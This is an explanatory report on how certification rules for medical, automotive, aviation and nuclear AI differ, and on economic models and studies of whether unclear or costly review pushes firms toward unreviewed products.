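# Does Regulatory Uncertainty Push AI Toward Less Scrutinized Uses?

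## How AI systems are certified, and which uses escape review

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) differently depending on its use. An AI system that diagnoses disease, steers a car, flies an aircraft or controls a nuclear reactor can fall under safety rules much older than the technology, and its maker may have to satisfy a regulator before releasing it. A program that offers suggestions to a doctor, or helps a driver who stays responsible for the car, may use similar technology and still go on sale without a regulator's review. One worry in AI policy is that when certification rules are unclear, companies will build products that don't need certification.

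Programs that predict similar heart problems can differ in whether they need regulatory review. In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared Tempus ECG-AF, which analyses electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients aged 65 and over. According to MPO's *FDA OKs Tempus ECG-AF AI-Based Algorithm to Identify AFib Risk* (2024), it looks for signs that a patient will experience atrial fibrillation or flutter, two kinds of irregular heart rhythm, within the next year. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document on programs that advise health professionals, describes a hypothetical program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to require review of that program.

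Both programs estimate a patient's chance of heart trouble and pass the estimate to a health professional, but they use different inputs. The FDA treats an ECG waveform as a "pattern", and software that analyses a pattern fails one of the four conditions that Congress set in 2016 for exempting such advice. A single laboratory result is ordinary medical information. Small changes can put the blood-test program back under review. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), an FDA presentation to industry, gives two examples: making a prediction for the next 24 hours, and using genetic data with no established relevance.

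So a company able to build either program has a reason, unrelated to performance, to prefer the blood-test version. Whether companies act on such reasons is an empirical question, as is whether their motive is uncertainty about the rules or simply the cost of following them.

### Premarket review and intended use

Premarket review is a regulator's examination of a product before anyone may sell or use it. Regulators also write standards, investigate accidents and order recalls, including for products they never examined in advance. Unlike these forms of oversight, premarket review requires the maker to pay for evidence before it earns anything from the product, and a refusal can leave the maker with nothing to sell.

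Whether a product needs this review often depends on its intended use, the purpose its maker gives it. Piermatteo, in *Is my Product a Medical Device?*, an FDA training module, explains the idea with diapers. Adult and infant diapers do the same job, but only the adult diaper is a medical device, because incontinence is a medical condition in adults and normal in babies.

A maker cannot determine a product's intended use just by choosing its words. *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), a US federal regulation, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Labels, advertisements and the product's design can show that intent, and so can knowingly offering the product for a purpose the company never advertised. But if doctors use an already authorised device in a new way, the company's knowledge of this does not by itself prove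 that it intends the new use.

In *Step 1*, part of an online guide for software developers, the FDA asks them to assess each function separately. One app can therefore contain a function that needs review and several that do not.

A system's legal position depends heavily on its purpose, so a company can sometimes change that position by relabelling the system. Relabelling means changing the system's stated purpose, or the human's stated role, while the system does much the same work. Displacement, the broader term, means shifting investment or deployment from a use that regulators review to one that they review less or not at all. A company that abandons a diagnostic program to build a scheduling tool has displaced its effort without relabelling anything.

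### Who approves what

In US medicine, the FDA certifies devices, and the route depends on risk. According to the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, most high-risk devices need premarket approval, most moderate-risk devices need 510(k) clearance, and most low-risk devices need no review before sale. A 510(k) clearance lets a company sell a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, so its maker can use the De Novo route, and once the FDA grants the request, that device can serve as a predicate for others. Tempus ECG-AF has a 510(k) clearance. In June 2026, the hospital system NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared EchoNext, a tool its researchers helped develop that reads ECGs for signs of structural heart disease such as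 faulty valves. EchoNext's developers had compared it with 13 cardiologists on 3,200 ECGs, and it correctly identified 77% of the structural problems, while the cardiologists identified 64%. Such testing takes money and access to patients' records, and a company whose product escapes review can decide how much of it to do.

No US federal agency approves the safety of a new car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. Many other countries require government approval first, according to *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology* by Owens, then the agency's deputy administrator. The standards cover only a small part of a vehicle. For the rest, NHTSA relies on its power to investigate defects and order a recall when a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk. Owens saw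 no federal barrier to putting automated driving on the road, except for vehicles whose unusual designs do not comply with the existing standards. Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) attributes that problem to standards that mostly assume a human driver. It also finds that there is no standardised way to evaluate the safety of the more automated systems, from those that a driver must supervise at all times up to robotaxis. States control how vehicles operate on their roads, and their rules vary. California, for instance, requires a permit to test or deploy a car that drives itself, but not one whose driver must supervise throughout.

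Aviation has perhaps the most thorough premarket review of the four sectors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines an aircraft's design, including its onboard software, and issues a type certificate only after the applicant shows that the design meets airworthiness standards. The worse the consequences of a software failure, the more rigour the FAA expects in how the developer wrote and tested the code. If a design has a novel feature that the standards did not foresee, the FAA can write special conditions for it, so the applicant may start work before the FAA has set the exact requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency does the corresponding work in the EU. A program that stays on the ground, such as one that helps an airline plan spare-parts orders, is not part of the aircraft's design and needs no type certificate, although other rules may govern its use.

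The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each US nuclear power plant, and the licence holder is responsible for the safety of what it installs there, including software. Equipment that shuts down the reactor, keeps it shut down or limits the release of radiation in an accident is "safety-related" and must meet the strictest quality requirements. The NRC has long let operators make many changes to a plant without its prior approval. The operator must first evaluate the change, and needs approval if, for example, it would make an accident more than minimally more likely. How AI fits into this scheme is still under discussion. The NRC held a public workshop in September 2026 on regulatory and technical considerations for AI across the nuclear sector, according to its web page *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title follows an executive order on what federal agencies should call AI.

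### Uses that receive less review

Each of these sectors has uses of AI that get lighter scrutiny than the rest, or none before deployment. Four of them matter most for the question of displacement:

- Advice to professionals. Software that gives a doctor information or recommendations can fall outside FDA device regulation if the doctor is able to check the basis for them.
- Consumer products without medical claims. The FDA does not review a low-risk product for a healthy lifestyle, such as a fitness tracker, if the maker avoids claims about disease.
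- Supervised automation. A car may steer and brake for itself while the driver has to watch the road, and a cockpit system may propose an action that the pilot has to approve.
- Work classed as not affecting safety. In a nuclear plant this could be a program that searches maintenance records or drafts paperwork.

Both the boundaries of these categories and the leniency can change. NHTSA does not approve driver-assistance systems in advance, but it can recall them like any other part of a car. The FDA considers the blood-test heart program legally a device but has said it will not enforce the requirements, a practice known as enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a commentary on FDA law, that the agency can withdraw this policy later.

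### Unclear rules and costly rules

A company may avoid review because of regulatory uncertainty or regulatory burden. Uncertainty means not knowing which rules will apply to a product, what evidence will satisfy them, or how long review will take. Burden is the known cost and delay of complying with a rule, however clear the rule is. A company that knows it must run a two-year clinical trial faces a heavy burden but little uncertainty, while one that cannot find out whether the regulator wants a trial faces uncertainty even if compliance turns out to be inexpensive.

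Political arguments tend to conflate regulation with regulatory uncertainty. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) distinguish them in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, replying to President Trump's executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws. They argue that a lack of clarity disrupts innovation far more than regulation itself does. Their claim concerns how much companies invest and invent, so evidence for it only weakly supports the displacement claim, which is that uncertainty shifts companies' effort toward less scrutinized uses. A company could respond to an unclear rule by waiting, or by spending less on everything, without moving toward unreviewed products.

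Regulatory uncertainty and regulatory burden call for different remedies. Clearer guidance can remove uncertainty without reducing any of the costs. A cheaper procedure reduces the burden but may not help a company that still cannot predict the outcome.

Uncertainty can also be about the route through review or the boundary of what needs review. When the route is uncertain, the product clearly needs review, but the review's cost, length or evidence standard is unknown. HeartBeam, which makes a cable-free home ECG system, got FDA clearance for its software only after appealing a refusal, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA clears 12-lead, cable-free home ECG monitoring system*. When the boundary is uncertain, it is unclear whether the product needs review at all. In the FDA's heart examples, a program that predicts an event within 24 hours needs review and one that predicts "future"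 events does not. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody has said where the line falls between them. The EU's boundary is also unclear. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* lists the point at which decision support becomes a regulated device among the questions that the legislation does not definitively answer.

Developers who are unsure whether a product needs review can ask the FDA, either informally by email or through a formal request for a determination. Piermatteo cautions that neither kind of reply amounts to permission to sell. Asking also carries a risk, since the FDA may say that the product needs review.

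### Telling the explanations apart

A company's sale of an unreviewed product is weak evidence that regulatory uncertainty influenced its choice, because the company may never have wanted to build the reviewed version. Three questions help to distinguish companies that changed course from those that did not.

If a company understood the requirements but chose a cheaper product to avoid the cost of meeting them, it was responding to regulatory burden rather than uncertainty. That can still be displacement, and it may still worry a regulator, but better guidance would not have prevented it.

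If a program marketed as advice in fact decides what happens to the patient, its maker has relabelled a reviewed use. If the program really does only part of the job, the maker has built a more modest product, and the public has lost a capability without necessarily taking on a hidden risk. The label is a poor guide to which of these has happened. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, in medicine, the law uses the maker's stated purpose to separate informing a decision from driving it, whereas an AI system's actual influence depends on how people behave when they use it.

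The nearest thing to a test of whether rules affect deployment is to check whether deployment changed when a rule did. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its 2022 guidance, under which software that gave a doctor a risk score for a specific disease counted as a device. The software did not change that day. If rules steer what companies build, such products should have been scarcer under the 2022 guidance and should become more common now that it has been relaxed. But AI also improved quickly over the same years, so a new product may result more from a better model than from looser guidance.

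Less scrutinized uses are not necessarily more dangerous. Regulators exempt many products because they can do little harm, which is why most low-risk devices reach the market without review. Exempt software can also prevent harm. Programs that warn doctors about dangerous drug interactions can fall outside device regulation, and a hospital that went without them while waiting for a reviewed version could well injure more patients. The danger depends on the task, how carefully the maker tested the system, and what people would have done without it. Regulatory review is one way to assess these factors in advance, and without it someone else has to assess them.

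## How an unclear rule changes what a firm chooses to build

Suppose a company has software that can diagnose a disease. It can take the diagnostic product through FDA review, or remove the diagnosis and sell the rest now as an exempt tool at a lower price. An unclear rule may push the company toward either option or make no difference, depending on what is unclear and how much cash the company has.

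### A firm with two possible products

Let V be the value of the reviewed product to the firm on the day it launches. To get there, the firm pays C up front for testing and paperwork and then waits T years. Money that comes later is worth less today, at a yearly discount rate r. The reviewed product is therefore worth, today,

V·exp(−rT) − C

where exp(−rT) is the fraction of V that remains after the wait. The exempt product has no review cost and no wait, but it does less, or its maker can promise less, so it earns less.

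With V = 100, C = 20, T = 2 years and r = 10%, discounting over the wait reduces the product's value to about 81.9, and subtracting the review cost leaves 61.9. If the exempt product is worth 60, the firm narrowly prefers review.

If review cost 25 instead of 20, the reviewed product would be worth 56.9, and the firm would sell the exempt one. A wait of two years and three months would have the same effect. The firm knows the rules perfectly in both cases, so the burden of review alone causes the displacement. If the exempt version always earns 60% of V, review pays only when V is above about 91, because the cost of 20 does not shrink with the market. Clear but expensive rules should therefore displace products for rare conditions and small groups of patients first.

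If review takes either one year or three, with equal chances, instead of a known two years, the average delay is unchanged but the reviewed product's value rises to about 62.3. Launching a year early gains the firm 8.6, while launching a year late loses it 7.8, because discounting takes the same percentage each year from a smaller remaining value. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about average returns, is therefore slightly better off with the uncertain delay.

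Real managers may not reason this way. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with real payments in which almost all subjects violated the standard theory, which predicts that people prefer a fixed prize on a random date to the same prize on the average date. But moderate caution does not change the firm's choice here. A firm that valued money logarithmically, so that each doubling of its payoff mattered equally, would value the uncertain review at about 61.7, still more than 60.

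Knowing the delay in advance could even increase displacement. If the FDA told each firm whether its review would take one year or three, the firms facing three years would expect 54.1 from review and switch to the exempt product. Stewart (2010) makes a similar point about drugs in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, a literature review for a committee on patient safety and health IT. A company certain that a trial will take ten years may be less willing to start than one that wrongly expects five.

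### Running out of money, and refusal

The firm's calculation changes if it has only two years of cash. If the review is certain to take two years, the firm can just survive it, and the product is still worth 61.9. When the review might take three years, the firm has an even chance of going bankrupt before it can launch. The product is then worth half of 90.5, minus the 20 already spent, or about 25, so the firm builds the exempt version, which is worth 60. A 12% chance of a three-year review would be enough to make it switch.

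Uncertainty is the cause here, since the average delay has not changed, but it works through the firm's finances. A large company with the same product and regulator would still choose review. A start-up might escape the problem by raising more money, but investors cannot predict the review either, so they may refuse or demand a bigger share of the company. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen similarly observe that larger companies are better able to absorb costs and delay investment.

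An unclear standard of evidence can affect even a rich firm. Suppose the FDA will refuse one product in ten, and a firm learns whether its product is one of them only after paying for the tests. The reviewed product is then worth 53.7, less than the exempt one, so no firm applies. If the FDA had said at the outset which products it would refuse, firms would have submitted the other nine for review. Part of the loss is regulatory burden rather than uncertainty, because refusals lower the average return. But early information would recover most of the loss without the FDA approving any product it would otherwise have refused.

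### When the firm may need review and not know it

Now suppose there is a 30% chance the FDA will decide that the exempt product needed review all along, and that enforcement would halve its value. The product's expected value falls from 60 to 51. The firm with a review cost of 25 had chosen the exempt version because 60 was more than the 56.9 it expected from the reviewed one, but it would now choose review. In this example, any chance of enforcement above about 10% is enough to change its choice.

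An unclear boundary therefore discourages unreviewed products compared with a clear exemption, but encourages them compared with a clear rule requiring review. Under the clear requirement, a firm could not lawfully sell an unreviewed version, while under the unclear rule it has a 70% chance of selling one undisturbed. People who disagree about whether vague boundaries push AI toward less scrutinized uses may be comparing them with different clear rules.

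Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the Federal Trade Commission, worked out the general case. A party chooses how far to go, x, without knowing where a court will draw the line. Let L(x) be the harm it does, which it must pay for if the court finds against it, and F(x) the chance that the court does so. At the socially best level of x, the party's gain from going a little further is

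[1 − F(x)]·L′(x) − F′(x)·L(x)

where the dash means the rate of increase as x rises. The left-hand term is the extra harm that the party expects never to pay for, and it tempts the party to go too far. The right-hand term is the added risk of having to pay for everything, and it makes the party hold back. Either can be larger, so a vague standard may produce too much caution or too little.

Whether a firm presses close to the legal limit or stays well inside it depends largely on the penalty for a slight breach. Calfee and Craswell found that if a party pays only for the harm beyond the limit, the right-hand term disappears and uncertainty always leads to too little compliance. Something similar should hold for software. If the FDA responds to a product just over the line by asking for a new label, the firm loses little by building close to the boundary. In the example, an exempt product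 that lost a tenth of its value would still be worth 58.2, compared with 56.9 for going through review. If the FDA instead takes the product off the market, a careful firm will drop borderline features long before anyone objects.

Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) complicates the displacement claim. The two law professors argue that greater legal uncertainty hurts a firm when regulators pursue the worst offenders first, because the firm gains nothing from complying by a wide margin but is more likely to be punished the further it strays. Uncertainty helps a firm that needs advance approval from a cautious regulator, because an average case would be rejected anyway and a wider spread of possible readings of the law can only improve its chances. If the FDA behaves like both regulators, vagueness in the law would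 make unreviewed products less attractive and applications more so. However, their result concerns uncertainty about what the law means, so it does not apply to uncertainty about how long a clinical trial will take or what it will cost.

### The option to wait

A firm that does not like either product today can also wait. Economists analyse waiting as an option, like the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10% interest rate, building now has an expected value of $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $386. Both choices are profitable on average, but a firm that builds today commits the $800 before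 it knows next year's price.

Waiting is valuable when a firm cannot recover its money once invested and can still invest later. A company about to lose its market to a competitor gains little by waiting. When both conditions hold, it can be best to hold off until the benefits are twice the cost, even under ordinary assumptions, according to *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982). Dixit and Pindyck developed the approach at book length in *Investment under Uncertainty*.

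Clinical trials fit the first condition, since nobody can resell a half-finished trial. In the earlier example, seeking review is worth 61.9 to the firm and selling the exempt product is worth 60. Suppose the FDA will publish guidance in a year that sets the review cost at either 2 or 38. The average is still 20, so committing to review today is still worth 61.9. If the firm waits, it can seek review if the cost is 2 and sell the exempt product if the cost is 38. After discounting for the lost year, that plan is worth 63.3, so the firm waits. It may still end up selling the exempt product, but it would do so because review is known to cost 38, not because the cost is uncertain.

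For the same reason, uncertainty need not push firms toward a safe alternative. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, describes an economy hit by an energy cartel that may or may not last. Investors can build energy-using plants, which do very well if the cartel collapses and badly if it survives, or energy-saving plants, which earn a middling return either way. Neither kind of investment can be reversed, and idle money earns nothing. Over a range of conditions, investors build nothing, because even the energy-saving plants would prove a mistake if the cartel collapsed. With an even chance of collapse each period and next period's income worth 90% of today's, they wait if two conditions hold. Energy-using plants must earn less than about 82% of what energy-saving ones do while the cartel lasts, and energy-saving plants must earn less than about 82% of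 what energy-using ones do once it has gone. If the cartel survives long enough, investors rush into energy-saving plants together.

An exempt AI product resembles the energy-saving plant, since it earns a middling return whatever the regulator decides. But the comparison holds only if the exempt product is as hard to undo as the plant, and software often isn't. A firm that can cheaply sell a stripped-down version while it waits, and drop it later, gives up almost nothing. If the exempt product's 60 arrives as steady income, selling it during the year of waiting raises the value of the plan to wait from 63.3 to about 69. This displacement is temporary, but observers who looked only at that year's products could easily mistake it for permanent. The firm is more likely to pause if the exempt version needs its own sales force and hospital contracts, or if the firm has only one team of engineers.

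Bernanke also points out that uncertainty affects the decision only if firms expect it to shrink soon, because they are waiting for information. Firms have no reason to wait on a boundary that has been vague for ten years, but they may stop investing when an agency announces new guidance for next year, until it arrives. In medical devices, the information may come from a competitor. According to a study that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite, the first device of its kind spends about a third longer in approval than later ones, so each firm has a reason to let another go first.

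### Designing a product to fall outside the rule

So far the exempt product's value has been fixed at 60, but engineers may be able to raise it. If they raise it to 65, the firm will sell the unreviewed version, because going through review is worth only 61.9. Stewart calls this "circumventive innovation", in which a firm develops something new that escapes the regulation, as when a bank responds to rules on cheques by developing electronic funds transfer. In compliance innovation, a firm develops something new to satisfy the rule, as when carmakers invented cleaner engines to meet emissions limits. In Stewart's account, the kind of innovation depends on the rule's scope, because firms can escape a narrow rule but must comply or shut down if it covers the whole industry.

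Device regulation covers all of medicine in principle, but it has exemptions, and engineers can design products to fit them. For example, the maker of an ECG program can look for a blood test that predicts the same disease and build a program around that test. This changes the product itself, not just its label, because the new program uses different data. It may be worse than the ECG program, or it may be cheaper and good enough.

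Firms can design around a rule most easily when it is clear, since the bank has to know what counts as a cheque. So a shift towards products designed to be exempt is weak evidence that firms are confused by a rule, and may well mean that they understand it and find it expensive to follow. It is hard to say how often firms design around rules, because the research that Stewart reviewed dealt almost entirely with compliance innovation. Park, Wu and Funk (2025), in *Regulation and Innovation Revisited*, still describe the findings on restrictive rules and innovation as conflicting. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that after the EU's data protection law took effect, some start-ups exploited regulatory niches while others left the market, and only the survivors are easy to study.

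### Whether the shift is harmful

Firms choose by profit, but a shift into less scrutinized uses could still benefit everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that adopt it will be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. In the model, the best policy is to adopt first where a disaster would do the least damage, and let more dangerous sectors follow as confidence grows.

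In one illustrative example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, it would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors would be unable to stop using the technology. Full adoption should then take about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong.

Private firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Sectors where a disaster would do great harm to society but little to the firms would adopt early, and a tax at the same rate in every sector cannot reverse that order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better than leaving firms alone by banning adoption in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting the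 other sectors choose freely.

Exemptions for low-risk products already look something like the policy that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, which is to adopt AI first in uses with less potential harm. If AI companies move from diagnosis to step counters and appointment scheduling, they roughly follow that order. They depart from it where an exemption depends on something other than potential harm. For example, advice to a doctor can be exempt because the doctor can check it, even when the patient is gravely ill.

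Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the dangers simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where it learns only by using the technology. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and there is an even chance that it also does 25 of harm in each. Using it widely in the first period loses 2.5 on average. But regulators can then withdraw the system if harm appears and keep it if none does. With the second period counted at 90%, the chance to keep a harmless system is worth 4.5, so wide use is the better choice even though the expected harm in the first period exceeds the benefit. If nobody could withdraw the system, the best choice in this example would be not to use it at all.

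For Gans, then, early deployment in lightly regulated uses could provide valuable evidence. Premarket tests may miss harms that depend on how people react to a system, and Gans expects laboratory learning to work less well for these harms. In the model, evidence of harm appears automatically once enough people use the technology. In practice someone has to collect it, and if nobody must report injuries from exempt software, regulators may learn little from its wide use. Evidence from one use may also not apply to another. Data from ten million sleep tracker users will not show much about whether the same company's software can read a mammogram. Withdrawing a tool also gets harder once a hospital has reorganised its staff around it.

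### Three different patterns

Burden and the two kinds of uncertainty should leave different traces in what firms build:

| Cause | Who sells unreviewed products | Likely effect of a clearer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | Firms with small markets or expensive reviews, whether or not they are short of cash | None, unless review also becomes cheaper or faster |
| Uncertainty about the route | Firms short of cash, or unable to tell whether the regulator will accept their evidence; others may wait | Some of these firms return to review, and postponed applications arrive together |
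| Uncertainty about the boundary | Firms that expect weak enforcement; cautious ones seek review or trim their products | More unreviewed products if the regulator draws the line generously, fewer if strictly |

The trimming should be visible in the products. If developers fear crossing a boundary they can't locate, they will sell programs that predict heart trouble over ten years and avoid predictions for next week, although the FDA's published example of a reviewed program concerns only the next 24 hours. If they know the boundary and want to avoid the cost of review, their products should cluster just short of it.

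The FDA's January 2026 guidance both widened the exemption and clarified parts of it, so it cannot be used to separate the effect of burden from the effect of uncertainty. A better comparison would use a rule that became clearer without becoming less burdensome, for example through a document that spells out which tests the FDA already expects.

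## Studies that separate unclear rules from costly ones

The FDA has published such documents for several types of medical device. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, used them to find out why the first device of its kind takes longer to win approval than later ones.

### Guidance documents and approval times

Stern, then an economist at Harvard Business School, studied high-risk devices such as pacemakers, heart valves and coronary stents. The data cover approvals from 1977 to 2007, according to a conference abstract of the same work, Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*. The FDA gives each narrow type of device a product code, and Stern compared the first company to enter a new code with the second. Pioneers spent 34% longer in review, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the follower. Earlier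 studies of drugs had found the opposite, an advantage for early entrants.

MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals* (2015) explains how Stern estimated the cost of the delay. In a survey of device companies, the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market was about $94 million. If the company's money could have earned 11.5% a year elsewhere, a 7.2-month delay costs about $6.7 million, or 7% of that total. The estimate leaves out sales lost because the patent keeps running during the review. In the earlier numerical example, adding 7.2 months to the two-year review would reduce the reviewed product's value from 61.9 to about 57.1, enough for the firm to sell the exempt version instead.

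Pioneers might wait longer because FDA reviewers need time to understand a new technology, or because neither side knows what the application should contain. Stern's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, separates these explanations and finds that technological novelty has little to do with approval times. For example, the FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart back into rhythm, in 1983, and from 1998 it gave some modified versions a new product code. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that those versions were also delayed, although reviewers had years of experience with the technology.

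Across nine types of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published guidance. The drop ranged from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, which release medicine into an artery. Companies first applied to sell these stents in 2002, but the FDA did not publish its criteria for them until 2008, when it had already received five applications and approved four.

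This is the best available evidence that unclear requirements slow approval, but the 40% may overstate the effect of the guidance documents. The FDA tends to write guidance once it has seen several applications, and reviewers who had handled five stents might well have handled the sixth faster even without guidance. Approval times also come only from companies that applied, so the data leave out any firm that built something else because guidance was missing.

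Stern's study is about uncertainty over the route through review, since every device in it clearly needed review. But the outcome it measures is time. If a lack of guidance reliably adds seven months, an experienced company can plan for the delay, which is then a burden rather than an uncertainty. Clearer rules would reduce both, so the two are harder to separate in practice than by definition.

The findings on small firms bear more directly on displacement. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, from Smith School of Business, reports that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. According to FDAnews, small firms made 6.9 to 17.2% of pioneer entries in devices, compared with 36.4 to 54.5% in drugs, so small companies can be pioneers where the rules treat pioneers better. This fits the idea that long reviews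 hurt cash-short firms most, although pioneers also have to pay for more research and persuade doctors to try something unfamiliar. The small firms in Stern's data entered after another firm had opened the market, with devices that still needed FDA approval, which is a different response from leaving regulated products altogether.

*How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?* (Kwon, Youtie and colleagues, 2022) examines the development of nanomedicine, instead of approval times, around a 2007 FDA report on how the agency would approach the field. It found that uncertainty slowed the step from research to technical applications, particularly on emerging topics, and traced the slowdown to reduced business activity. The theory of waiting predicts this result, but the study covers a single event in a single field, shortly before a financial crisis that could have reduced business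 activity by itself.

### Making review cheaper

The most detailed evidence on regulatory burden comes from the FDA moving whole types of device to a lower risk class. Class III is for high-risk devices, Class II for moderate-risk and Class I for low-risk, and each step down means lighter review before sale. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses and digital mammography machines, and a larger group moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998.

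Rogers used stacked difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome, such as patents per year, for the device types affected by each reform with the change for similar types that the FDA left alone. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, the gap between the two changes is the effect of the reform. Stacking gives each reclassified type its own comparison group before pooling the results, which avoids errors that can arise when reforms happen in different years. Rogers tried three comparison groups and preferred the one that matched each device type with those that had the most similar record over the previous five years. The groups had followed similar trends for a decade before the reforms.

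The timing also strengthens the evidence. The FDA took about ten years to announce its decision on contact lenses because much of the evidence sat in confidential company files, so firms could not easily have prepared for the change. Rogers excluded reclassifications that companies had requested. After those, patenting jumped in the year of the announcement and the long-run gains were more than twice as large, perhaps because companies petition when they have a product ready to sell.

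The table gives yearly averages per device type and the estimated effect of each reform, using the preferred comparison.

| Outcome per year | Before, Class III to II | Effect | Before, Class II to I | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (not significant) |
| New firms patenting | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | n/a | n/a |
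| Hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (borderline) | 0.21 | −0.4 (borderline) |

Moving a device type from Class III to Class II raised patenting by about 140% and submissions to the FDA by about 315%. The number of companies submitting their first ever device rose by 600%, but only from one every 14 years to about one every two years. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 12 reforms, and the margin of error on patents runs from about 2 extra a year to about 21.

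Moving devices from Class II to Class I is the closer parallel to exempting AI software, because it removed premarket review altogether. Its effect on innovation was smaller. Patenting rose by about 63% in the preferred comparison, but chance could explain the increase. The estimated increase was large among patents that a language model identified as describing medical devices, but close to zero among health patents excluding drugs. The number of new firms that started patenting did rise, by about 72%.

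These effects come mainly from regulatory burden. In the survey that Rogers relies on, FDA-related costs averaged $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device, and companies had sold the affected devices for years. But the FDA typically issues device-specific requirements, called special controls, when it moves a device from Class III to Class II. For tests that measure the drug tacrolimus in the blood, it used a guidance document that also covered a similar test. Companies therefore got a route that was both cheaper and clearer.

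Knowing how to get through FDA review also seems to matter, apart from its cost. New device submissions rose by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of review and by about 50% among those with the most. Company size was not correlated with this experience in Rogers's data, so a shortage of money cannot easily explain the gap. A newcomer that doesn't know how to get through review can find a clear rule about as hard to predict as a vague one.

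### Did the extra effort come from somewhere else?

If lighter review had drawn engineers away from neighbouring products, patenting for those products should have dropped. Rogers tested this on closely related device types and found no statistically significant change after either reform. After a move from Class III to II, the related types had about 2.4 fewer patents a year, with a margin of error from 5.5 fewer to 0.7 more, and 0.06 fewer submissions. Some diversion is possible, but it would be smaller than the average gain of 11.6 in the devices the FDA reclassified.

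This weakens one version of the displacement claim. If the effect works in reverse, strict review of a product mostly suppresses work on it rather than moving that work to neighbouring products. Rogers attributes the result to specialisation, since many device inventors are doctors who work in one field and use the devices themselves. A contact lens expert is unlikely to switch to heart monitors when the rules for lenses change.

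AI companies may be less tied to one field. A team that can train a model to read scans can also build software that drafts the radiologist's report. Rogers's test would miss such a move because it covers only neighbouring types of regulated device, so it cannot detect companies that come from unregulated software or leave for it. It also doesn't show what the new entrants would have done otherwise. Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that 19 were new firms rather than subsidiaries of large ones. Their founders must have given up some other project or job, but nobody recorded what it was.

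### Safety and lawsuits

Rogers reports that severe adverse events did not increase. For devices moved from Class III to II, that is true of the combined count of serious events, which rose by an amount within the margin of error. But hospitalisations alone rose by about three a year per device type, from a baseline of 0.25, and that increase is statistically significant in the preferred comparison and under three other estimation methods. The increase could be due to more patients receiving the devices, but too few of the 12 types appear in insurance claims to calculate a rate per procedure. Rogers's rough cost-benefit calculation values the added harm at about $11 million a year per device type, compared with $32 million for the extra patents.

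After the move from Class II to Class I, serious events fell relative to the comparison group. This relative drop of 1.8 hospitalisations a year is larger than the 0.14 a year these devices had before, which is possible only because reports about the comparison devices rose. Manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, just as the reforms began. Rogers acknowledges that this probably inflates the early declines, but shows that reports from hospitals and other sources fell too.

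Rogers favours legal liability as the explanation. In the 1990s, a company whose device had 510(k) clearance could often block an injured patient's lawsuit by pointing to the FDA's decision. A company selling an unreviewed Class I device had no such defence, so the reform exposed it to lawsuits and gave it a reason to make the device safer. Large companies increased their safety-related patenting most and had larger falls in serious events. This is consistent with the liability explanation, because a small company can escape a huge award through bankruptcy and so has less to lose.

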